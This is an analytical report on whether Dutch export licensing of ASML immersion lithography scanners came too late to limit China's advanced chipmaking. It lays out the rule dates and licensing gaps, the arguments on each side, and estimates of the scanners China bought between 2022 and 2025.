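# Whether Dutch lithography licensing came too late to constrain China's advanced chipmaking

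## Lithography machines and the sequence of export rules

Dutch export rules carry unusual weight because one Dutch company, ASML, builds most of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns on computer chips. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. In September 2023, the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for ASML's newer immersion machines, and in September 2024 it extended the requirement to older models that Chinese chipmakers use widely. Critics say the Dutch rules came too late because Chinese factories used the interval to buy the machines that now make their advanced chips. Others answer that those factories are still limited by the lack of a more powerful kind of machine, which ASML has never delivered to China.

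### What a lithography scanner does

A chip factory, or "fab", makes chips by building up many patterned layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, the fab deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive resist, prints a pattern into the resist with light, develops the resist, and etches away the excess material. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

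The lithography scanner does the printing. It shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the blueprint of one layer, shrinks the image and focuses it on a small area of the wafer. It then moves the wafer slightly and prints the same image again, until the whole disc is full. A formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest structure a scanner can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

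CD is the critical dimension, or resolution. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor k1 accounts for all the gains a chipmaker can make by tuning the optics and the process.

Immersion DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35, higher than any lens can reach in air, so λ/NA is about 143 nm. With k1 near 0.27, close to its practical minimum, the resolution is about 38 nm. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which they steer with mirrors because glass would absorb it. The standard EUV scanner has an NA of 0.33, so λ/NA is about 41 nm. At equal k1, it prints features about three and a half times finer than an immersion DUV scanner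 does.

A fab without EUV can still print features smaller than 38 nm by multi-patterning, printing one layer in several exposures or with extra processing steps. ASML tells its customers that EUV can often print the same layer in one exposure, with fewer masks and a better yield (the share of chips that work). Even on the most advanced chips, DUV scanners print most of the layers, and EUV prints the most intricate ones.

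Besides resolving fine features, a lithography scanner has to align each layer precisely with the one below. The alignment error, called overlay, matters more as features shrink. Better overlay is a main advantage of ASML's newer immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, over the older NXT:1980i.

ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. In DUV it competes with two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon, so any common export policy had to include Japan. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a machine that reached a Chinese fab before a rule took effect may keep printing wafers for decades, as long as it gets parts and service.

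### Node names, and the companies involved

Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation, or node, with a number of nanometres, such as 28 nm, 14 nm or 7 nm. The number once tracked a real dimension of the transistor but is now only a name, with a lower number meaning more transistors in the same area. A "7 nm-class" process is about as dense as the N7 and N6 generations from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's leading contract chipmaker. Neighbouring metal lines on an N7 chip are roughly 40 nm apart.

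A scanner's resolution is easily confused with the process node it serves. The NXT:1980Di, a version of the NXT:1980i, has a resolution of 38 nm. Asia Times describes it as a machine designed to make "38nm chips", but there is no 38 nm node. The same scanner can serve a 28 nm production line or, with enough multi-patterning, a 7 nm-class one, which is much of the reason its export is hard to control.

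Two Chinese companies recur in the dispute, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC) and Huawei. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1 and N+2, and the next generation N+3. Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company, designs advanced chips but depends on SMIC to make them, since US rules bar it from buying American goods without a special licence. Their joint work drew wide attention in late August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had reportedly made on its N+2 process with ASML's DUV machines. The Dutch government had announced its export rule that March and published it in June. Asia Times places the rule after the phone, which is true only of the date it took effect.

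### The rules in order

The first restriction applied to EUV machines. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. US officials then lobbied against the sale for months, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML dates the restriction on its EUV sales to 2019.

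That episode also explains why the US government needed Dutch help. US law could cover a foreign-built machine if American components made up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had audited the EUV scanner and that, according to one source, the machine fell below the threshold.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, restricted equipment for China's advanced fabs. Under the rules described in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip any fab in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory chips past set limits. The equipment restrictions bound American toolmakers from the same day, and from 12 October BIS also limited the help that US persons could give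 such fabs. ASML could still ship immersion scanners from the Netherlands.

In late January 2023 the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment but published little about it. On 28 January ASML (2023) mentioned only "steps" towards an agreement between governments, which it did not name, and warned that turning the agreement into law would take time. The Dutch technology magazine Bits&Chips named the three countries in *Export controls won't affect bottom line this year, says ASML*. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, inferred the likely terms from indirect evidence.

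The Dutch government announced its controls to parliament on 8 March 2023, published the order on 30 June and put it into force on 1 September, according to its *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). From that date ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i or any later immersion scanner. The NXT:1980i stayed outside Dutch control, as ASML pointed out in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023).

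Deliveries of the newer machines continued after 1 September. China Daily quoted ASML as saying it had licences to keep shipping them until the end of the year. Caixin Global's *ASML Says It Can Ship Restricted Chipmaking Gear to China* (2023), a Bloomberg report, gives the same end date. Shortly before the end of the year, the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

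On 17 October 2023 the US government went further on its own, announcing a rule that also covered the NXT:1980i, though only for certain advanced fabs. The rule took effect on 17 November (Covington, *US expands October 7, 2022 export controls restrictions on advanced computing*, 2023). The 25% threshold had previously been an obstacle, so BIS cut it to zero for certain lithography machines. ASML would now need permission from the US government as well (van Gerven, *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government*, 2023).

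On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The US rule exempted some countries from the zero de minimis threshold, as Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) had noted, and the Dutch change moved licensing for these two models from US to Dutch authorities. ASML called it "a technical change" in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Since then the Dutch government has decided export licences for the whole line of immersion scanners.

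Later rules did not change that coverage. The Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection tools to its controls from 1 April 2025 (*Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened*, 2025). ASML's annual report gives the date as 15 January, when the minister announced the change. In November 2025 the European Union copied some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion scanners, into its common list. This changed nothing for ASML, which already needed Dutch licences for these machines.

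### How long each gap lasted

The licensing gap for a machine runs from 7 October 2022, when the US rules began to apply, to the day the machine came under the Dutch licence requirement.

| Machine | Dutch licence requirement | Licensing gap | A second date that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | In place by 2018; last known licence for China expired 30 June 2019 | None | – |
| NXT:2000i and later | 1 September 2023 | Just under 11 months | Licensed deliveries to the end of 2023: just under 15 months |
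| NXT:1970i and 1980i | 7 September 2024 | 23 months | US licensing for certain advanced fabs from 17 November 2023: just over 13 months |

The last column matters because neither Dutch date marks when supply to SMIC's advanced lines had to stop. For the NXT:2000i and later, 11 months is too short because licensed machines kept arriving for another four months. For the NXT:1980i, 23 months is too long for fabs covered by the US rule, which lost access about ten months before the Dutch rule. Those fabs lost access to the older and newer machines within about six weeks of each other at the end of 2023. Other Chinese fabs could buy the NXT:1980i without a licence from either government until September 2024.

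Buyers also had much more warning of the 2023 rule than of the 2024 one. The Dutch government announced the 2023 rule in March, almost six months before it took effect and nearly ten months before the licensed deliveries ended. The minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, defended the notice as time for companies to adapt. It also gave customers time to place and receive orders, and Chinese purchases rose sharply in those months. The government announced the 2024 rule on a Friday and applied it from the next day.

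### A licence requirement is not a ban

The effect of a licence requirement depends on whether officials grant the licences, and Dutch licensing policy changed while the rule stayed the same. In September 2023 officials granted ASML licences for the NXT:2000i and later machines. By January 2024 the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expected none for those machines that year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). Officials can also withdraw a licence they have already granted, as they did in part at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware covered this under the headline *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*, although the withdrawal affected only a small number of customers.

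The Netherlands also controls EUV scanners through licensing. No Dutch statute expressly forbids their sale to China, but the government has not granted a licence since the one that lapsed in 2019, which in practice amounts to a ban.

The distinction between a licence requirement and a ban matters most for the NXT:1980i. Under the September 2024 rule, officials judge each application separately, "so this is not an export ban", according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* raised the possibility that Dutch officials would be more lenient with applications than American officials had been.

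ASML expected the change to have no effect on its finances, which suggests it did not expect licences to be generally refused. Customers in China still accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025. That share is weak evidence about the NXT:1980i because it also includes less advanced scanners and service work, but it shows that licensing did not close the Chinese market.

### Some fabs or the whole country

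Under the American rules of 2022 and 2023, a supplier has to establish what a fab makes to determine whether it needs a licence. BIS applies a "presumption of denial" to Chinese-owned fabs above the technical limits and decides case by case for fabs owned by multinationals.

Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, said the company understood that advanced manufacturing "only applies to a handful of fabs", so the NXT:1980i was off limits to those fabs but freely available to "the vast majority" of its Chinese customers (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). ASML could therefore lawfully ship the scanner to one Chinese fab but not to another owned by the same company. Restricting sales by fab spares the trade in ordinary chips, but it works only as well as the exporter and the regulator know what each fab is making, both now and after delivery. The presence of the scanner is little evidence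 of this, because it can be used for both 28 nm and 7 nm-class production.

The Dutch orders require export licences for specific types of machine. They apply to any destination outside the EU, and the government calls them "country-neutral", so ASML needs a licence to send an NXT:2000i to Taiwan as well as to China. Dutch officials therefore decide on every unit, including one bound for a fab that makes only older chips, and they can still decide by country, owner or fab.

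The restrictions seem to have differed by machine. For the NXT:2000i and later, ASML told customers in 2023 to expect no licences for "domestic Chinese customers", which covers every Chinese-owned fab, whatever it makes. For the NXT:1970i and 1980i, Dassen said in January 2024 that only a handful of fabs would go without. *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that the Dutch takeover of licensing that September brought the Netherlands into line with existing US restrictions, which suggests the same fab-by-fab approach under a different authority. A country-wide ban on all immersion DUV machines would be a new step. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies into such a ban, was still before Congress in late November 2026 and that the Dutch government opposed it.

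## What it would mean for the controls to have come too late

People disagree about the Dutch rules partly over facts, such as how many scanners China bought, and partly because they use "too late to constrain" to mean several different things. An export control can have more than one aim, and whether it came too late depends on the date it is compared with.

### Four things "constrain" can mean

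The strictest aim is to stop China from making 7 nm-class chips at all. The American rules of October 2022 came close to this, because they covered equipment for every Chinese fab at that level. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a 2023 article by Patel, Ahmad and Xie for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes the rules' milder official purpose as "to limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips".

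Another aim is to limit how many advanced chips China can make. After Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a House hearing on 19 September 2023 that the government had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to The Jakarta Post's *No evidence Huawei can make advanced smartphones in large volumes* (2023). By that standard, the controls can be working even though SMIC makes such chips, provided it makes few.

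A control can also aim to keep China behind the frontier. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. By this measure, the controls could still be working even if China's 7 nm-class output grew every year, as long as its gap with TSMC did not shrink.

The weakest aim is to add cost and delay. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's. It adds that Chinese chipmakers have been willing to absorb such costs. Higher costs restrain a state-backed company less than one that has to earn a profit.

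These aims overlap, because a country can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from another Washington think tank, makes this point about AI computing. Older chips need more electricity to provide the same computing power, but China is adding new energy sources quickly. If China could make enough 7 nm-class chips, it could be several generations behind in chipmaking but much closer in total computing power.

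### Late compared with what

Most critics measure the delay from October 2022, when the United States issued its controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) gives a gap of 9 to 11 months before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, while Fedasiuk and Torres describe a "two-year window" for stockpiling. The first period ends with the allied rules of 2023 and the second with the Dutch extension of 2024, so the two-year window fits the NXT:1980i but not the newer immersion scanners. Counting from October 2022 also assumes that the Dutch government could have acted on the same day as the American one.

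An earlier baseline is SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip, which the company was shipping by July 2021. A rule meant to prevent that chip would have had to come before then. By this standard, the American rules were also at least 15 months late, and only the refusal to sell EUV machines came in time.

Under a third baseline, a rule is late if the machines have already arrived. Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, attributed the jump in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a "buying spree" for ASML machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" (Centre for European Reform, *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*). Under this baseline, the notice a government gives matters as much as the date of its rule. Welch and Schneider (2024) suggested in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that Chinese stockpiling might also have made the American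 rules BIS issued in December 2024 partly obsolete already.

### Lateness and narrowness

A control is late if it covers the right sales but starts after many of them have happened. It is narrow if it leaves out machines, buyers or services that matter. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether the same rule, in force earlier, would have stopped a given sale.

The controls came too late for a sale such as an NXT:2050i that ASML shipped to a Chinese chipmaker in spring 2023. The Dutch rule of September 2023 covered that machine, so an earlier start would have let officials decide whether to allow the sale. For an NXT:1980i that ASML shipped in early 2024 to a fab making 28 nm chips, the problem was the scope of the controls rather than their timing. The American rule then in force reached only "a limited number of fabs", according to ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control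 regulations announcement* (2023), and the sale would still have been legal if that rule had started a year sooner.

Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero, according to an October 2025 report by the bipartisan US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The buyers said the 1980i machines were for less advanced fabs.

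Narrowness and lateness are easy to confuse because one can turn into the other. In September 2023 the Dutch list omitted the NXT:1980i, which was a gap in scope. Once the Dutch government added the machine a year later, the same gap looked like a delay. The two faults still need different remedies, because a wider rule ends narrowness from the day it takes effect but does nothing about scanners already in Chinese fabs.

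Some complaints fit neither heading because they concern how officials handle licence applications under existing rules. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker, which the House Select Committee does not name, applied for 196 American licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced equipment. Even so, the rules already covered these sales, and BIS chose to allow them.

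### The critics' argument

Put as a series of premises, the case that the Dutch rules came too late runs as follows:

1. During the licensing gap, China bought many scanners that prompt control would have kept out.
2. Those scanners can make 7 nm-class chips.
3. The supply of scanners limits how many such chips China makes.
4. Nobody can now undo the loss.

If all four hold, the rules came too late to limit volume, but not necessarily too late to keep China behind the frontier.

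The first premise combines a claim about purchases with a claim about what would have happened if the controls had come sooner. Trade figures can support only the claim about purchases. Many of the scanners went to fabs that make older chips, and an earlier rule aimed only at advanced fabs would have allowed those sales.

The second premise is less disputed. Patel and his co-authors note that TSMC used the original NXT:1980i to bring its own 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month.

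Their estimate of SMIC's capacity shows the reasoning behind the third premise. They assumed that SMIC's first 7 nm fab had 15 immersion scanners, each printing 165 layers an hour, and that every wafer needed 60 such layers. This gives about 30,000 wafers a month if the machines never stop. Scanner time is the only limit in this calculation. If poor yield or a shortage of HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips need, limited output before scanner time did, China could have bought fewer scanners and made just as many finished AI chips. The first premise is also somewhat at odds with the third, since the more scanners China bought, the less likely it is that a shortage of them limits its output today. The critics need only the weaker claim that China would have run short of scanners without the purchases it made in the gap.

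The fourth premise is that controls imposed late can no longer constrain China's advanced chipmaking, and several critics reject it. ASML's machines need regular maintenance from the company, and CNAS argues that cutting it off would significantly degrade China's immersion fleet "in just a year". Patel and colleagues thought the policy was failing and wrote that the cat was "already out the bag" on capacity. But they also listed measures, including limits on servicing and on light-sensitive resist, that they thought could stop the Chinese chip industry "in its tracks".

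### The opposing argument

The reply is shorter:

1. Making advanced chips at competitive density and cost requires EUV.
2. The Dutch government denied China EUV before any machine arrived.
3. So the control that matters was not late.

The second premise has good support. American and Dutch officials met in Washington to discuss the matter in late 2018 and January 2019, months before the licence lapsed unused (IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*). One challenge came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and no supporting evidence has become public, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that having a machine would not give Chinese engineers the knowledge to build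 and run such machines at a competitive standard.

People disagree more about the first premise. Gilli and colleagues hold that there is currently no alternative to ASML's EUV machines for making chips at 5 nm and below. SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that SMIC could make 5 nm chips with immersion scanners at a total process cost only about 20% higher. It estimated that lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of a 5 nm process and expected lithography costs to rise by 55–60%, which would add 17 or 18% to the total. These figures leave out the cost of extra defective chips, which could be large, since Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that puts yields for SMIC's process as low as 20%. Much therefore depends on how much extra cost still counts as "competitive".

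The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that competitiveness is what counts. A government that wants AI chips at almost any price may accept chips that no commercial customer would choose. The reply therefore works best if "constrain" means keeping China behind the frontier or raising its costs. The critics are mostly talking about volume, so both sides can be right. AEI's *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* accepts both that no EUV machine has gone to China since 2019 and that Huawei is nonetheless close to producing advanced AI chips by the millions.

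### A test case: the chip of July 2022

In July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study how they were made, examined a processor from a Bitcoin-mining machine called MinerVa and found that SMIC appeared to have made it with 7 nm technology (TechInsights, *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*). The chip had been shipping since July 2021, according to *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* (Tom's Hardware). News of the finding broke on 21 July 2022, eleven weeks before the American rules.

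SMIC could already make 7 nm-class chips before the licensing gap opened, using machines it had bought when no government restricted them, so the gap cannot have given it that ability. If "constrain" means stopping such chips altogether, the failure dates from 2021 or earlier, and Dutch delay after October 2022 did not contribute to it.

The chip is much weaker evidence about production volume. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Jason Abt of TechInsights expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited". TechInsights also said in its first account that the chip might be leading to a "true 7nm process" with scaled logic and memory cells, which implies that SMIC still had work to do. More scanners, and newer ones with better overlay, could have helped SMIC reach mass production.

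TechInsights later confirmed the 7 nm finding, but the title it used, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, overstates the finding. The text refers only to restrictions on the most advanced equipment, and Abt had explained that one cannot tell from a finished chip which tools made it.

The same reasoning applies to the Mate 60 Pro, the phone that prompted many of the complaints about lateness. Van Gerven wrote in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* in September 2023 that the phone's processor should surprise nobody, because multi-patterning with DUV scanners can reach 7nm. Wafers take months to produce, so SMIC must have started the first ones for the phone by about the beginning of 2023, and the scanners that printed them had probably arrived before the gap opened or soon afterwards. Machines that SMIC bought later in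 2023 would affect its output from 2024 onwards.

### Who has argued what

In its article of 12 September 2023, eleven days after Dutch licensing began, SemiAnalysis called the controls "failing" and predicted that SMIC and Huawei would have a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. People often cite the article in support of the "too late" view, but its main complaint about lithography was that the new rules were too narrow, because they still allowed scanners that China could use to expand 7 nm production. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, published the same month, took the other side. It described the phone as at worst a sign of cracks in the blockade and said the controls still appeared to have limited how many cutting-edge chips China could make in the near term.

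The best-known Dutch statement came in November 2023 from Dilan Yesilgöz, who had succeeded the acting prime minister, Mark Rutte, as leader of the VVD party and was ahead in the polls for that month's election. Asked about the export restrictions, she told Bloomberg that "it was probably better if we had taken them before". Air Freight News reprinted the story under the headline *ASML China export curbs came too late, Dutch PM frontrunner says*, which is stronger than the quotation. In the quotation, she does not say that the restrictions could no longer work or give a date by which the government should have acted. Other Dutch politicians objected to the restrictions themselves. Mustafa Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat who had once worked for ASML, said that even a good ally's unilateral change of the rules was "difficult to accept".

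ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban on EUV machines would leave Chinese chipmaking 10 to 15 years behind (TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban* (2024)). ASML has an interest in this view because it sells immersion scanners to China and would lose business under a wider ban.

In its October 2025 report, the House Select Committee credited the controls with "some success" but found "significant gaps". It praised the Netherlands for withholding EUV and judged that there had been only "limited expansion" of China's capacity for advanced logic chips since the US restricted SMIC in 2020 and extended controls to the whole country in 2022. It also complained that the American and Dutch governments had restricted immersion scanners "in halting steps", and that some restrictions still applied only to certain companies. The committee's recommendations deal mainly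 with the scope of the controls rather than their timing. It wants country-wide controls on the older immersion scanners.

Critics in 2026 have also focused on what the controls still permit. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) objects to the equipment and servicing that ASML is still allowed to provide. Fedasiuk and Torres, although they describe a two-year window, recommend a country-wide presumption of denial and limits on maintenance. Legislators can still act on these points, but they cannot change when a past rule took effect.

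## What China bought before the rules closed

The critics' first premise is that China used the licensing gap to buy many scanners that earlier controls would have blocked. ASML does not publish how many scanners of each type it sells to each country. The best substitute is an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which says China bought 26% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

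### Where the committee's figures come from

Over 11 months the committee collected sales data from five toolmakers, all of which cooperated: ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. It calculated ASML's percentages by dividing the number of machines sold to China, taken from the company data, by the worldwide total in ASML's annual report. It also showed each toolmaker the findings about that company and invited comments.

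The percentages therefore come from ASML's own records, which makes them better evidence than customs statistics or press estimates. But the committee assumed that the companies' data were accurate, and it has not published the underlying documents. Its figures for sales to chip factories in China may include sales to foreign-owned ones. Its data also leave out Nikon's immersion scanners and any machines that Chinese factories bought second-hand from other chipmakers.

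The committee says little about individual models. It does not give machine counts for either the near-tripling of Chinese NXT:1980i orders in 2024 or the end of orders for the newer models.

### From shares to machines

Multiplying China's share by ASML's worldwide sales gives an estimate of how many machines China bought. ASML's annual reports list 81 immersion scanners sold in 2022 and 125 in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026) lists 129 for 2024 and 131 for 2025.

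| Year | Immersion scanners sold worldwide | China's share of them | Immersion scanners sold to China | China's share of all system sales, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 | 14% |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 | 29% |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 | 41% |
| 2025 | 131 | Not published | About 80 (estimate) | 33% |

By this count China bought about 167 immersion scanners in three years, more than half of them in 2024. Rounding in the percentages changes each year's figure by less than one machine.

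The committee's other percentages are consistent with the figure of 90 immersion scanners. It put China's share of dry lithography machines, which print without water and serve less demanding layers, at 64% in 2024. ASML's *Financial performance* for 2024 reports sales of 374 DUV machines, which leaves 245 dry machines after subtracting the immersion scanners, and 64% of 245 is 157. Adding China's 90 immersion scanners gives 247, which matches the committee's figure for all lithography machines, 59% of 418. The 2023 figures agree to within one machine.

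Timing is a bigger uncertainty, because ASML counts a machine in the year it records the sale, which can be later than the delivery. At the end of 2024, for example, it had delivered three of its newest EUV machines but recorded sales of only two, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025). Some scanners in the 2024 row may therefore have reached China in late 2023. The totals can also include refurbished machines, which made up 27 of the 327 lithography systems ASML sold in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* on that year's results.

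The 2025 figure is much rougher because the committee's unit shares stop at 2024, so it can only be estimated from the value of sales. China took 33% of ASML's system sales in 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026). That was about €8.1 billion of the €24.5 billion total, compared with about €8.9 billion in 2024. If immersion scanners made up the same proportion of China's spending as in 2024, and prices did not change, China bought about 82 of them in 2025.

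That estimate may be too low. ASML's worldwide sales of dry machines fell from 245 to 148 in 2025, and if China also bought fewer of them, more of its money went to immersion scanners. A figure from 70 to 100 is plausible.

### Why China's share looks smaller in money

China bought 59% of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but accounted for only 41% of its system sales by value, mostly because it bought none of the expensive EUV machines. A standard EUV machine costs €160–180 million, according to heise online, and ASML sold 42 of them that year. It also recorded €465 million for its first two high-NA machines, a newer EUV type that prints finer features. EUV machines brought in roughly €7.2–8.0 billion of the €21.8 billion in system sales. Excluding them, China's share by value rises to 61–65%, close to its 66% share of DUV machines by number.

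The House Select Committee gives a third figure for China's share of ASML's 2024 revenue, 36%, which appears to cover everything ASML sold, including service and upgrades. Tom's Hardware wrongly describes the 41% for 2024 and the 33% for 2025 as shares of machines, when both are shares of revenue.

The number of machines is a better measure of whether China built up a fleet than its share of ASML's revenue. That share falls when EUV sales to Taiwan or South Korea rise, even if Chinese fabs have as many scanners as before. This happened in 2025, when ASML's EUV sales grew and China's share by value fell by eight percentage points, although its spending fell by only about a tenth.

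### Two figures that overstate the fleet

Two much larger numbers have circulated since late 2023, both from an interview that Shen Bo, ASML's China manager, gave to the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Shen said that ASML had about 1,400 machines installed in China. This number is real, but it includes metrology machines, which measure wafers and don't print them, as well as lithography scanners.

Systems that aren't for lithography add a lot to any count of ASML's products. According to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, only 327 of the 535 systems it sold in 2025 were for lithography. In 2024, 418 of 583 were. If the 1,400 machines in China had a similar mix, 850 to 1,000 of them would be lithography systems, and most of those would probably be dry, like most of the DUV machines ASML sells. This estimate is rough because the mix in China may be different.

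Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) reported that China would have 600 DUV machines by the end of 2025. Compared with the 1,400, this would have meant a shrinking fleet. ASML then explained that the figure was a mistranslation. Shen had been referring to the company's target of being able to make 600 DUV machines a year for the whole world by 2025 or 2026. Tom's Hardware added the correction at the top of the article but kept the headline. ASML sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025, less than half the planned capacity.

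### Three groups of purchases

About 230 of the immersion scanners in the table arrived between the American rules of October 2022 and the end of 2025. They fall into three groups, based on the model and the rule in force when ASML sold them.

The NXT:2000i and later scanners that China received before 2024 are the clearest case of controls arriving late. Their number has to be inferred from sales of the older NXT:1980i. If nearly all of the 90 scanners sold to China in 2024 were NXT:1980i machines, and sales of that model had nearly tripled from the year before, China bought 30 to 33 of them in 2023. About 25 of the 56 scanners it bought that year would then have been newer models.

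The inference relies on counting orders as deliveries, but ASML's waiting times are so long that a scanner can arrive a year or more after it is ordered. Counting every immersion scanner sold to China from October 2022 to December 2023 as a newer model gives a firmer upper limit of only about 60.

Some of these machines left the Netherlands under the licences that ran to the end of 2023, so an earlier rule with the same licensing policy might have let them through as well.

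The NXT:1980i scanners bought before 7 September 2024 form a larger group, which includes the 30 or so from 2023 and part of the 90 from 2024. ASML reports that it sold 170 lithography machines worldwide in the first half of 2024, and its *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024* lists 132 for the last quarter, which leaves 116 for the third. About 61% of the year's sales therefore fell before 7 September. Applying that share to China's 90 immersion scanners from 2024 gives about 55. The true number is probably a little higher, because China's share of sales dropped sharply at the end of the year.

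The American rule of November 2023 came too late to stop some of these scanners from reaching advanced fabs, and it never covered the ones sent to other fabs.

Everything sold after 7 September 2024 needed a Dutch licence. *Lithography systems*, a 2025 heise online article on the committee's report, noted that ASML still had permission to sell the NXT:1980Di to China.

| Purchases | Estimated machines | Why the controls did not stop them |
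|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later, before 2024 | About 25 | The rule came late; officials licensed the last deliveries |
| NXT:1980i, before 7 September 2024 | About 85 | Mostly narrow scope, partly late timing |
| Immersion scanners sold under licence, 7 September 2024 to the end of 2025 | About 115 | Officials granted licences |

About five more machines, of unknown model, date from the last months of 2022. The estimates are rough, but fairly large errors would not change the order of size. Late timing alone accounts for about a tenth of the immersion scanners China has bought since October 2022, and about half of them arrived when the Dutch government already had the power to refuse them.

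Even 25 newer machines, if most of them went to advanced lines, would be a large addition to the 15 immersion scanners that SemiAnalysis assumed for SMIC's first 7 nm fab.

### Which fabs received them

Nobody has published how many of the immersion scanners went to advanced production lines. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in October 2023 that the company was shipping systems to China for "mature and mid-critical nodes". Tom's Hardware took this to mean mainly 28 nm and older. Memory makers, which also bought immersion scanners, compete with SMIC for machines more than they add to its processor output.

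The customer lists are consistent with this, though not entirely reassuring. The House Select Committee names five companies on US restriction lists that were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker between 2022 and 2024:

- SMIC's Beijing operation
- YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory
- SwaySure, a memory company
- PST, a contract chipmaker
- SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao

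The committee links all five to Huawei. Four of the toolmakers also had other parts of SMIC among their top customers, including SMIC South, which runs the company's 7 nm lines. CXMT was a customer of four of the toolmakers. It is the leading Chinese maker of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM.

In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion in goods and services to Chinese companies that were already on a US list at the time. At the committee's exchange rate this is about €2.6 billion, or roughly a quarter of ASML's revenue from China. The figure excludes nearly all purchases by SwaySure, PST and SiEn, because the US government added them to its lists only in December 2024. Companies already listed at the time of sale accounted for 9% of ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined worldwide revenue, and including companies listed later raises that share to 19%.

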